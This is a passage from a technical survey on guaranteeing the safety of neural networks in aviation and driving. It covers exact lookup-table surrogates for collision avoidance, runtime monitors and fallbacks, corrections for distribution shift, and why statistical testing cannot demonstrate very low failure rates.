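The study used two simplified open-source systems. HCAS advises turns and has 40 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to closest approach, with 53,792 grid points each. VCAS advises climbs and descents and has nine networks with 4,053,465 points each. Christensen and colleagues tried 2 to 7 hidden layers with 25 to 200 neurons each, and trained every design five times. Networks with 3 to 5 layers of about 50 to 100 neurons gave the best balance. Training a network to pick the best advice instead of reproducing the table's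 score for every option also helped. In small networks, this cut the median share of entries that needed correcting by a factor of at least ten.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
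| Reduction from 4 GiB | about 860 times | about 18 times |
| Agreement at grid points with corrections | 100% | 100% |

Speed is not a problem. On a workstation processor, one answer took an average of 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, and the aircraft needs new advice only once a second.

The size reductions are less convincing, because the 4 GiB figure is for a much larger system. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A grid for the full range of conditions would have around 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a certified system.

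The simplified tables are also small. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets take. A more compact file format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, but other forms of exact compression, which the next section covers, can shrink the plain array too. The study shows that exact agreement is achievable, but not that a network is the best way to save memory.

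### Between the grid points

Real aircraft rarely fly exactly at a grid point. A network that gives the right advice for an intruder at 5,000 feet and at 7,000 feet could still give the wrong advice at 6,000.

Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding each input to the nearest grid point before using the lookup table or the network. The network then receives only inputs they have checked, but its advice is correct for a situation slightly different from the real one. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 5,000 feet away, that moves its assumed position sideways by about 390 feet. For comparison, a near mid-air collision usually means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

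The original system interpolates between the scores at neighbouring grid points. A Safety Net can therefore give different advice from the system it replaces, even though the two agree at every grid point.

Damour and colleagues instead checked whole regions of the input space, which they divided into boxes with table entries at the corners. For each box, a verifier had to prove that the network's advice at every point inside matched the advice at one of the corners. Boxes that failed this check went into the safety net. This method needs no rounding, but where the advice differs between corners, any of it counts as correct.

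Proofs over regions also take much longer. Although the 2021 work covered only aircraft at fixed speeds with no vertical separation, complete verifiers needed two to three days per network design. Christensen and colleagues leave these proofs to future work.

Rounding also lets engineers check a network of any size or design by running it on every possible rounded input. Bak and Tran (2022) used this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* to check whole encounters. They started from situations in which the aircraft had already come too close and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If they reached a normal starting position, the system was unsafe.

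The proof failed even though it assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Finer rounding revealed encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also led to collisions.

Those networks had no table of corrections, so the collisions are not evidence against Safety Nets. But the collisions do show that checking individual outputs is not enough to establish that aircraft stay apart. A Safety Net reproduces its table exactly, including any sequence of advice that fails to keep aircraft apart.

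### A monitor that hands over to a fallback

No table can list every image a camera might take. Engineers can instead add a monitor that checks for indirect signs of error and switches to a simpler system when it detects them.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built one for a network that helps an aircraft locate itself during a landing approach. They adapted a method that aircraft use to detect faulty GPS signals:

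1. The network finds the four corners of the runway in an image and estimates how uncertain each coordinate is.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. The software calculates where the corners should appear from that position and compares them with the network's corners.
4. It divides each difference by its expected size, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting in step 2. If the total exceeds a threshold, it rejects the image.

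The check works because the network supplies eight coordinates, two for each of the four corners, while the solver computes only six unknowns for the aircraft's position and orientation. If the network has misplaced one corner badly, usually no combination of position and orientation fits all four.

Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 images and tested them on 1,261. The version they used for the monitor had an average error of 0.8 pixels. They simulated a fault in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The totals for these faulty cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases. This is good evidence that the monitor can detect one large, artificial fault, but it does not establish how well it would detect smaller or more varied ones.

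The threshold determines how often the monitor rejects good images. With two spare coordinates and accurate uncertainties, a threshold of 9.21 rejects 1% of them. At 30 images a second, that is 18 false alarms a minute. The network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing its uncertainties by about 20%. Without that correction, the monitor would reject about 4% of good images.

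The monitor also misses one kind of error. If the network shifts all four corners in a way that matches another aircraft position, the solver finds that position and the differences almost vanish. The check then passes even though the aircraft's instruments show the wrong position.

### Faults in the hardware

A proof about a network covers the weights that the engineers analysed. Cosmic rays or electrical leakage can flip bits in memory and change those weights. In the common 32-bit format, a single flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10^36. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence that supervises activations, the intermediate values inside a network.

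About 143,000 training images were run through each of three image classifiers to record the range of activations at selected layers. When the classifiers are in use, extra layers compare each activation with the recorded range and replace any value outside it. A range recorded from samples may be too narrow, as it was for the networks for encrypted data, but without faults, none of the test images produced an activation outside the range.

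For single random bit flips, the range check caught between 98.9% and 100% of the flips that silently changed a correct classification. With ten flips per image in the weights, all in the bits that affect a number most, the unprotected networks silently misclassified at least half of the images. Setting out-of-range activations to zero reduced this to about 1% or less. Clamping them to the edge of the range worked much less well in two of the three networks, probably because a clamped activation is still as large as the largest normal one.

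Some flips produce infinities or NaN values, which are easy to detect but hard to repair. With ten flips in the weights, such values occurred in 22% of runs for one network and 26% for another, even with the protection. Geissler and colleagues assume that the system can then rerun the network or use a fallback, such as an emergency stop. Rerunning it helps only if the flip affected a temporary value, because a damaged weight stays damaged until the system reloads it.

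### What missed detections do to the guarantee

A clamp on the output catches every violation of an output limit, because it tests the required limit directly. A monitor for errors will usually miss some, so the strict requirement becomes a statistical one. If the network produces outliers on a fraction p of inputs and the monitor misses a fraction m of those outliers, then a fraction p × m of all inputs produces undetected outliers. With p = 1.5% and m = 1%, that is 0.015%, or about one input in 6,700. Both p and m depend on the input distribution.

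The fallback can fail as well. Geissler and colleagues estimate the probability of a loss from each type of fault as

P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))].

If the monitor detects 99% of failures and the fallback handles 99% of those it receives, about 2% of failures still cause a loss. The formula slightly overestimates the total, which is safer than underestimating it.

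Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, extend the landing monitor to account for faults it misses. For each image, they calculate a protection level, a limit on the position error that holds with a required probability even if an undetected fault is present. The software compares this level with the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the protection level is higher, the aircraft has to rely on its other instruments. A fault the monitor might miss is acceptable as long as the resulting error would probably be small.

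Without assumptions about the faults, the protection level would be infinite because of the blind spot described above. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues therefore assign an assumed probability to each fault on a list and add an allowance for rare combinations that are not on it. The reliability of the result depends on how accurate those probabilities are. Engineers can estimate them for GPS from a long record of satellite faults, but a new vision network has no such record.

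Monitors that look for unusual inputs can miss many of a network's failures. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a network that detects runways. One type checks that the aircraft is within its intended operating conditions, and another checks that the image resembles the training data. They measured the residual hazard, which *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines as the remaining safety gap between the monitored system and one with a perfect network. Using both types reduced it from 0.202 to 0.127, so almost two thirds of the hazard remained. False alarms also offset some of the benefit. One reason for the misses is that a network can fail on an image that looks familiar, just as it can succeed on a strange one.

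Measuring m is also hard, because only real outliers provide evidence about it. By the zero-failure formula, a tester must see the monitor catch 299 outliers without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of them. Collecting that many takes about 20,000 inputs if 1.5% of inputs give outliers, and about 30 million if one in 100,000 does. Testers can create artificial faults instead, as Valentin and colleagues did, but the result then applies only to the faults they thought of.

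## Whether the inputs met in service are the inputs assumed

Faults in service may differ from the invented ones engineers used to test a monitor, and a network's ordinary inputs may also differ from those the engineers assumed. A statistical criterion depends on an assumed input distribution and a strict guarantee depends on an assumed input domain, either of which can be wrong.

In the two-input example network, if all inputs move to the corner where both exceed 0.8, the share of outputs above 1.8 rises from 1.5% to 37.5%, no matter how many samples the original test used. The proven bound of [0, 2] on every output can fail only if inputs leave the square. For example, if miscalibrated sensors send 1.2 for both inputs, the output is 2.4.

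Software can check whether an input lies in the square with four comparisons, but it can't tell from a single input whether the distribution has changed, since (0.9, 0.9) is a normal input both before and after the change. If every input moves to the corner, three in a row are good evidence of the change, because three independent uniform inputs would all land there only once in about 16,000 tries. If only 5% of inputs come from the corner and the rest still spread over the whole square, a tester would need over a hundred inputs to detect the change reliably, even though the outlier rate more than doubles, to 3.3%.

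Shifts occur even when people try to avoid them. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Error rates were 50 to 100% higher on the new sets. Cauchois and colleagues also computed ordinary conformal margins with 95% coverage on nine data sets, then reweighted the test cases along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even slight reweighting often pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

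### Averages that hide the hard cases

A network can score well on average because most inputs are easy. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks with the tables they imitate. The networks agreed with the tables in 92.3% to 98.5% of states where the tables' advice is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where the advice is to turn.

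Boniol and colleagues give no overall figure, but one network's results show how an average would hide the problem. The network agreed in 97.8% of the clear states and 57.4% of the others. If 95% of the states were clear, its overall agreement would be 95.8%. It would then pass a statistical criterion with ε = 5%, despite giving the wrong advice in over 40% of the situations the system exists for.

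The comparison is limited because it counts a weak left turn in place of a strong one as a disagreement, the same as no turn at all. Boniol and colleagues also don't say whether they tested each network only on the part of the table it was trained for. If they tested networks on other parts too, the figures make the networks look worse than they are.

The obvious remedy is to set a separate limit for each group of inputs, like the subgroup limits in Dalla Corte's aviation proposal. Cauchois and colleagues point out that a guarantee that holds in every group also holds for any mixture of the groups. A day with many more conflicts than usual would therefore not invalidate the guarantee, although a change in the inputs within a group still could.

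### Copying the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues replaced the networks with binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches merge. A diagram for "(x and y) or (y and z)", for example, needs only three questions if it checks y first, while a truth table needs eight rows. If y is false, the result is false. If y is true, the diagram checks x, and it checks z only if x is false.

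They built the diagrams as follows:

1. They numbered the grid values of each of the six inputs and wrote the numbers in binary, which takes 30 bits per state. They used a code in which neighbouring values differ by one bit, so that nearby states share more branches.
2. For each piece of advice, they built a diagram that returns "true" for exactly the states where the table gives that advice.
3. They searched for an order of questions that makes the diagrams small. For one table, this cut the number of questions from 902,180 to 483,638.
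4. They converted the diagrams to C code and compared the code with every entry in the table.

The finished code takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each of the five tables. The original tables take 944 MB each, but they also store a score for every option. An array with one byte of advice for each of the roughly 90 million states would take about 90 MB. The networks are smaller, at about 0.5 MB per table, but were slower on average on every device tested. On four embedded boards, the diagrams averaged 3 to 7 microseconds and the networks 72 to 514.

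When a full table is available, engineers may not need to choose between a strict and a statistical criterion for its replacement, because an exact copy agrees with the table at every entry, whatever the input distribution. However, the diagrams discard the scores that ACAS Xu combines when several aircraft are nearby. Storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. There is also no table to copy for a network that estimates distance from a camera image.

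The exact copy also made it possible to check the table itself. Of ten safety properties that researchers had proposed for the ACAS Xu networks, four fail on at least one of the five tables. A network can therefore pass a strict check that the table it was trained to approximate would fail. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the contest checks six of the ten properties on only one of the 45 networks each, so those proofs don't cover the situations that the other 44 handle.

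### Choosing a domain for camera images

For a camera, the simplest input domain is every possible combination of pixel values. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, found that verification over this domain always produced counterexamples. Experts rejected them because the images, some without any texture, were very unlike anything a camera records. An engineer would prefer a domain such as "images of a road that bends sharply to the right", but that is practically impossible to write as limits on pixel values.

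Cheng and colleagues worked with an Audi network that suggests where a car should drive next. They defined the domain by the values of neurons near the network's output:

1. They ran training images through the network and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one layer. A neuron with values of 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6 would get the range [−0.1, 0.6].
2. They trained a small bend detector, which uses the same neurons to decide whether the road bends to the right.
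3. A verifier considered all neuron values within the recorded ranges for which the detector reports a bend. It proved that the network never suggests steering far left for any of them.
4. In service, a monitor has to raise a warning whenever a neuron leaves its range.

The proof covers only the last few layers, so the number of pixels doesn't matter. For any image in which the detector reports a bend, either the monitor raises a warning or the proved property holds. A shift in the inputs therefore makes warnings more frequent instead of making the proof false. Even without a shift, if the monitor's ranges for five neurons are set from 10,000 independent images not used in training, up to 0.1% of new images from the same distribution would trigger a warning. At 30 images a second, that is up to 1.8 warnings a minute.

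The bend detector is the weak point because the proof doesn't apply to images in which it misses a real bend. Cheng and colleagues therefore claim only a statistical guarantee when the detector is imperfect. Detectors for some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, did little better than chance. The verifier also could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead when the road bends right.

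Yang and Rinard needed no detector for their idealised road scene, because their tiles divide the camera's possible positions and angles instead of its images. The calculation for 960,000 tiles took about 15 hours on 40 processors. If their length unit is 5 centimetres, as they suggest, the proved limit on the error in sideways position is just over 63 centimetres, and the largest error they found by sampling was 46 centimetres. For 99% of the positions and angles, the proved limit is below 13.3 centimetres.

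These two limits amount to a tiered criterion, but the 99% gives all camera positions and angles equal weight. A vehicle that spends most of its time in the worst 1% would benefit much less from the inner limit. The method also needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Adding camera height in 100 steps would create 96 million tiles, which the same processors would take about two months to process if each tile took as long as before. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether a given image is one that their idealised camera could produce.

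Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the domain. The Marabou team contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark in which a generator shears images of handwritten digits and the verifier checks a range of generator settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. The guarantee covers the distortions that the generator has learned, which may differ from those that occur in practice.

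### Allowing for a bounded shift

A tester can also build an allowance for shift into a statistical criterion. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is at most ρ, then

outlier rate in service ≤ outlier rate under the test distribution + ρ.

If a fraction ε of outputs may fall outside the range in service, the range must therefore contain at least a share 1 − ε + ρ of outputs under the test distribution. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) multiplies this share by 1 + 1/m to account for the finite number m of calibration samples. If ρ is as large as ε, the range would have to contain every output, and no number of samples can establish that it does.

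The table gives the upper limit needed for ε = 2%, without the sampling correction. The normal and Cauchy columns are for outputs that follow the standard normal and standard Cauchy distributions.

| Allowed shift ρ | Share required inside | Example network | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.77 | 2.05 | 16 |
| 1% | 99% | 1.84 | 2.33 | 32 |
| 1.9% | 99.9% | 1.95 | 3.09 | 318 |
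| 2% | 100% | 2 | none | none |

The allowance raises the limit only a little if outputs quickly become rarer as they get larger, and a lot otherwise. For the example network, it raises the limit to the strict bound of 2, which holds for any shift within the square.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated unstable oscillator, raising the standard deviation of its random noise from 0.10 to about 0.14. They wanted 77% coverage and allowed for a shift of 22.5%, so they set the error limit to cover 99.5% of the original runs. This limit covered 95.9% of the noisier runs, while an uncorrected limit covered only 55.7%. The corrected limit exceeded the 77% target because the formula allows for the worst possible shift of a given size, and the added noise was a milder shift than that.

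Other measures of distance can give tighter results. Cauchois and colleagues developed corrections for a family of them, including the chi-squared distance. To calculate it, divide the probability density in service by the density in testing, subtract 1, square the result and average over the test distribution. If the distance is c and the test outlier rate is p, the rate in service is at most p + √(c p(1 − p)). For the example network with a limit of 1.8, the two bounds compare as follows:

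| Inputs in service | True outlier rate | Total variation bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% whole square, 5% corner | 3.3% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| All in the corner | 37.5% | 97.5% | 61% |

The chi-squared bound is tighter in both cases, but it is not finite if the system can meet inputs in service that had zero probability under the test distribution.

Sensor drift needs a different treatment because even a small drift can raise the total variation distance to 1, its maximum. This happens if a sensor that reports whole numbers starts to read 0.1 too high, since no new reading then matches an old one. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows every case to move a little and a fraction ρ of cases to move by any amount. If the small movements change the error by at most s, the engineer takes the limit that covers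 a share 1 − ε + ρ of test errors and adds s to it.

### How large a shift to allow for

All of these corrections require a figure for the size of the shift. Hashemi and colleagues estimated theirs from 300,000 simulated runs. An engineer with that many runs from real service could calibrate on them and would need no correction, but without any such data the engineer has to guess the size of the shift. Cauchois and colleagues suggest finding the group of existing test cases with the largest errors and choosing an allowance that covers it. They reason that future data may well shift by as much as the existing groups differ from each other.

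Real shifts can be too large for any useful allowance. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, reports that on the tasks where coverage failed catastrophically, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. The total variation distance is always at least as large as this gap, so the allowance ρ would have had to be at least 0.68, and no guarantee with ε below 68% would have been possible.

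Recalibrating for current conditions can reduce the remaining shift. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that has to avoid two other vehicles. Their software measures the other vehicles' sideways speed, and a generative model produces calibration data to match. An extra margin allows for the model's errors. When the car planned its whole route at the start, margins from fixed calibration data led to frequent collisions. The corrected margins met the 90% coverage target in all ten traffic conditions, five of which the model had not seen in training. But these conditions differed mainly in how far sideways the other vehicles were heading, which their sideways speed reveals. The software could miss a change that doesn't affect that speed, such as a wet road.

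### When the correct answer changes

Whether a limit on the network's output holds in service depends only on the inputs, because the network always gives the same output for the same input. A limit on the error also depends on the correct answers, which can change even when the inputs don't. For example, worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance at the same speed. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a case in which an arbitrarily small shift changes the correct answers and raises the error rate from 0 to 1.

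A strict guarantee for a surrogate has the same weakness, because the surrogate reproduces any error that brake wear introduces into its reference model. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) handles changes in the inputs separately from changes in the correct answers, which makes its corrections more efficient than guarding against every joint change in the two.

If a vehicle measures the real distance after each stop, its software can adjust the range as it goes. In adaptive conformal inference, the software sets the range for a nominal miss rate ε_t, which it updates after each prediction:

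ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ(ε − Z_t).

Z_t is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the range adjusts. A miss widens the next range, and a success narrows it slightly. Whatever the shift, there are at most εT + (ε + γ)/γ misses in T predictions. With ε = 1% and γ = 0.01, that is at most 102 misses in 10,000 stops.

The rule may achieve this with useless ranges. For example, two misses at the start would make the next range infinitely wide. Misses can also cluster, because a change in the weather can cause a burst of errors after a long run of successes has narrowed the range. Fang (2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that without assumptions about the shift, no method with bounded ranges can keep the miss probability below a target at every step, because the correct value can always jump after the software has fixed the range.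 Fang's method instead controls the average miss probability, but if the average covers only recent predictions, it must cover a long period for the ranges to be informative.

### Attackers choose their inputs

The methods above treat inputs as random or at least unplanned, but an attacker looks for inputs that cause harm. Suppose an attacker can change each input of the example network by up to 0.05 without leaving the square. The output never falls when an input rises, so the best attack is to raise both. The output then exceeds 1.8 for 3.25% of starting points, compared with 1.5% without an attack.

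Widening the range can compensate for such small changes. This attack raises the output by at most 0.1, so if a limit of 1.77 holds for 98% of inputs without an attack, a limit of 1.87 holds for at least 98% with one. Aolaritei and colleagues note that methods designed for adversarial changes tend to give overly wide ranges.

However, the attacker may also choose when to attack. If the network receives a new independent input every second, one of the vulnerable 3.25% arrives about every half minute, and the attacker only has to wait for it. Reducing the share of vulnerable inputs only makes a patient attacker wait longer. A strict guarantee prevents the attack if it covers every input the attacker can produce.

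The choice of domain also depends on what an attacker can do. The textureless images that experts rejected in the Audi study are irrelevant on an ordinary drive. But someone who has broken into the connection between the camera and the computer could send those images, so a proof against that attack has to cover them. Someone who can only put stickers on road signs is limited to images the camera could record.

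## Whether a failure rate can be shown to be low enough

Even if nobody attacks the system and the inputs in service follow exactly the distribution the engineers assumed, the engineers still have to show that the outlier rate is low enough. Civil aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour, and set looser limits for less severe failures. By the zero-failure formula, showing a rate of 10^-9 with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion independent trials without a failure.

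### From hours to outputs

The aviation limit is a rate per hour, but sampling a network gives a rate per output. A network that runs five times a second produces 18,000 outputs an hour. If every outlier causes a failure and outliers are independent, a limit of 10^-9 failures an hour allows 10^-9 / 18,000, or about 5.6 × 10^-14, outliers per output. Airbus proved a bound of 0.0004 outliers per output for its braking surrogate, which would allow about seven outliers an hour at that speed.

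The table shows what a tester needs for 95% confidence if no failures occur. The last column assumes a computer that draws random inputs and checks a million outputs a second.

| Failures per hour | Outliers per output | Hours of operation | Random samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 5.6 × 10^-8 | 3,000 | 54 million | 54 seconds |
| 10^-5 | 5.6 × 10^-10 | 300,000 | 5.4 billion | 1.5 hours |
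| 10^-7 | 5.6 × 10^-12 | 30 million | 540 billion | 6 days |
| 10^-9 | 5.6 × 10^-14 | 3 billion | 54 trillion | 1.7 years |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 flying continuously. The computing times are much shorter, but they apply only if software can generate realistic inputs and check whether each output is an outlier. This is easy when the check is a fixed limit on the output and possible for a surrogate with a fast reference model, but not for a camera network whose inputs have to come from real drives.

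### What correlated outputs change

Outputs produced five times a second are not independent, because the scene barely changes from one to the next. The figure of 5.6 × 10^-14 is still safe, since the chance of at least one outlier in an hour is never more than 18,000 times the chance per output, but it may be stricter than necessary. If outliers came in runs of 50, each lasting ten seconds and causing one failure, the network could have 50 times as many outliers, or 2.8 × 10^-12 per output, and still meet the hourly limit.

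Correlation does not shorten a test in real operation, because the test outputs are correlated too. The tester still needs 3 billion hours, however many outputs the network produces per hour. Correlation also makes the common mistake of counting every output as an independent trial more serious. A tester who counts one hour without an outlier as 18,000 independent trials would report an outlier rate of at most 0.017%, with 95% confidence. If the hour contains only 360 independent ten-second stretches, the tester could claim only that the rate is at most 0.8%, with the same confidence.

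Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may make more sense than a limit per hour.

### Why testing stops short

Littlewood and Strigini's paper was one of two in 1993 to argue that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software. The other, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came from NASA's Langley Research Center. It starts from the fact that software does not wear out. Software failures, like those of a neural network, look random only because the inputs arrive at random.

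A system with a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour mission has an average time to failure of about 10^10 hours. A tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

Developers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, which software engineers call reliability growth modelling. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years.

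Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures and 1/70 after 130. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

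A fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way to become confident in the fixed system may be another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network is more drastic than fixing a line of code because it can change every weight, so a long failure-free record for the old network is weak evidence about the new one.

Neither argument makes 10^-9 an unreasonable target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They conclude that combining tests with other kinds of evidence raises the reliability one can demonstrate, but not to this level.

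### Faster tests and other replies

Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a test takes R seconds, the system receives K inputs per second and its failure probability over a mission of t seconds may be at most P, the expected testing time until the first failure is about

RKt / P.

With R = 0.1 seconds and the same requirement as before, the wait is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one a month. They thought this exception had little practical value, because engineers cannot choose to give a flight control system fewer inputs, and slow systems usually take longer to process each input.

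The exception is more useful for small neural networks. Many of them keep no memory between inputs, so a tester can try inputs in any order without simulating the time between them. If parallel hardware shortens each test to a microsecond, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to about 11 years on one machine, or six weeks on 100 machines.

The harder problem is the input distribution. By the total variation bound, an error of ρ in the distribution can raise the outlier rate by as much as ρ. Without further assumptions, engineers who claim 5.6 × 10^-14 must therefore know how often each kind of input occurs to about the same accuracy. Learning that from service data would take about as many hours as the test they were trying to avoid, so fast computers solve the sampling problem only for an assumed distribution.

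Another reply is that neural networks with the usual activation functions differ from ordinary software in being continuous, meaning that similar inputs give similar outputs. Littlewood and Strigini argue that testers of digital systems cannot assume continuity. Engineers can also often calculate how quickly a network's output can change. In the two-input example network, changing both inputs by at most 0.005 changes the output by at most 0.01. Running the network on a grid with a spacing of 0.01 takes 10,201 runs, and the highest output is 2. Every point of the square is within 0.005 of a grid point in each input, so no output exceeds 2.01.

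This is a strict guarantee obtained by testing. But with five inputs, the same grid would have more than 10 billion points, so verifiers bound whole regions instead. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design life-critical systems from the start so that formal proof and reliability analysis are tractable. For a neural network, that could mean keeping the number of inputs small.

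Engineers can also combine several systems and hope that they rarely fail together. If two networks each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one in 100 million. If they share 1% of their failures, both fail on one in a million, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, because directly measuring how often both systems fail takes as many tests as measuring one very reliable system. Training on the same data is an obvious reason for networks to fail on the same inputs.

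Despite these difficulties, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Adding up the probability of regions

An engineer who has the network's weights and a formula for the input distribution can compute the outlier rate instead of estimating it from samples. The computation uses branch and bound, which divides the inputs into boxes and checks each one. A strict verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but a probabilistic verifier continues sorting the boxes. A box is safe if the upper limit on its output is within the permitted range, and unsafe if the lower limit is above that range. The verifier splits any undecided box again.

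The true outlier rate is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes.

For the example network with a limit of 1.8 and uniform inputs, the probability of a box is its area. Interval propagation is enough to sort the boxes. For x1 between a1 and b1 and x2 between a2 and b2, the output is at most b1 + b2 − ReLU(a1 − b2) and at least a1 + a2 − ReLU(b1 − a2). The first split produces four quarters. Three have upper limits of 1 or 1.5 and are safe. The quarter near (1, 1) has limits of 0.5 and 2, so it is undecided. Further splits give these results:

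| Side of the smallest boxes | Unsafe | Undecided | Outlier rate is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0% | 25% | 0% and 25% |
| 1/4 | 0% | 6.25% | 0% and 6.25% |
| 1/8 | 0% | 4.69% | 0% and 4.69% |
| 1/16 | 0.78% | 2.73% | 0.78% and 3.52% |
| 1/32 | 0.88% | 1.27% | 0.88% and 2.15% |
| 1/64 | 1.10% | 0.61% | 1.10% and 1.71% |

The last row proves that the outlier rate is below 2%. The whole calculation takes 105 pairs of limits and needs no δ, while an earlier test needed 6,000 samples to have a good chance of showing the same thing.

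The advantage is much greater for rare outliers. Suppose the limit is 1.9999999. In each round, only the box that touches (1, 1) remains undecided. After 23 rounds and 93 pairs of limits, that box has an area of about 1.4 × 10^-14, which is below the 5.6 × 10^-14 that aviation's hourly limit allows. Sampling would have taken 54 trillion runs. The amount of computation depends on how complicated the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is and how tight the limits are, not directly on how rare the outliers are.

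The example is favourable because it has two inputs and all its outliers are in one corner. An engineer could also prove that no output exceeds 2, and would lose almost nothing here by doing so. Rounding errors also matter at this scale, because numbers just below 1 are about 10^-16 apart in double-precision arithmetic, and about 500 errors of that size would add up to the entire allowance. Adding up the small undecided probabilities, instead of subtracting the safe ones from 1, avoids most of this problem.

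The computed rate depends on the assumed distribution, but an engineer can allow for some kinds of error in it. If no input is more than four times as common in service as assumed, the outlier rate is at most four times the computed one, so a result of 1.4 × 10^-14 would remain just about acceptable. But no such factor exists if two saturated sensors repeatedly send exactly (1, 1), because the assumed distribution gives that single point zero probability.

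### What these methods achieve on real networks

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, present a tool called PV that works in this way. It always splits the box with the highest probability first, and it uses CROWN's linear relaxation to bound the outputs. They measured how often three of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks break one of the proposed safety rules, assuming uniform inputs. The exact counts come from another tool:

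| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

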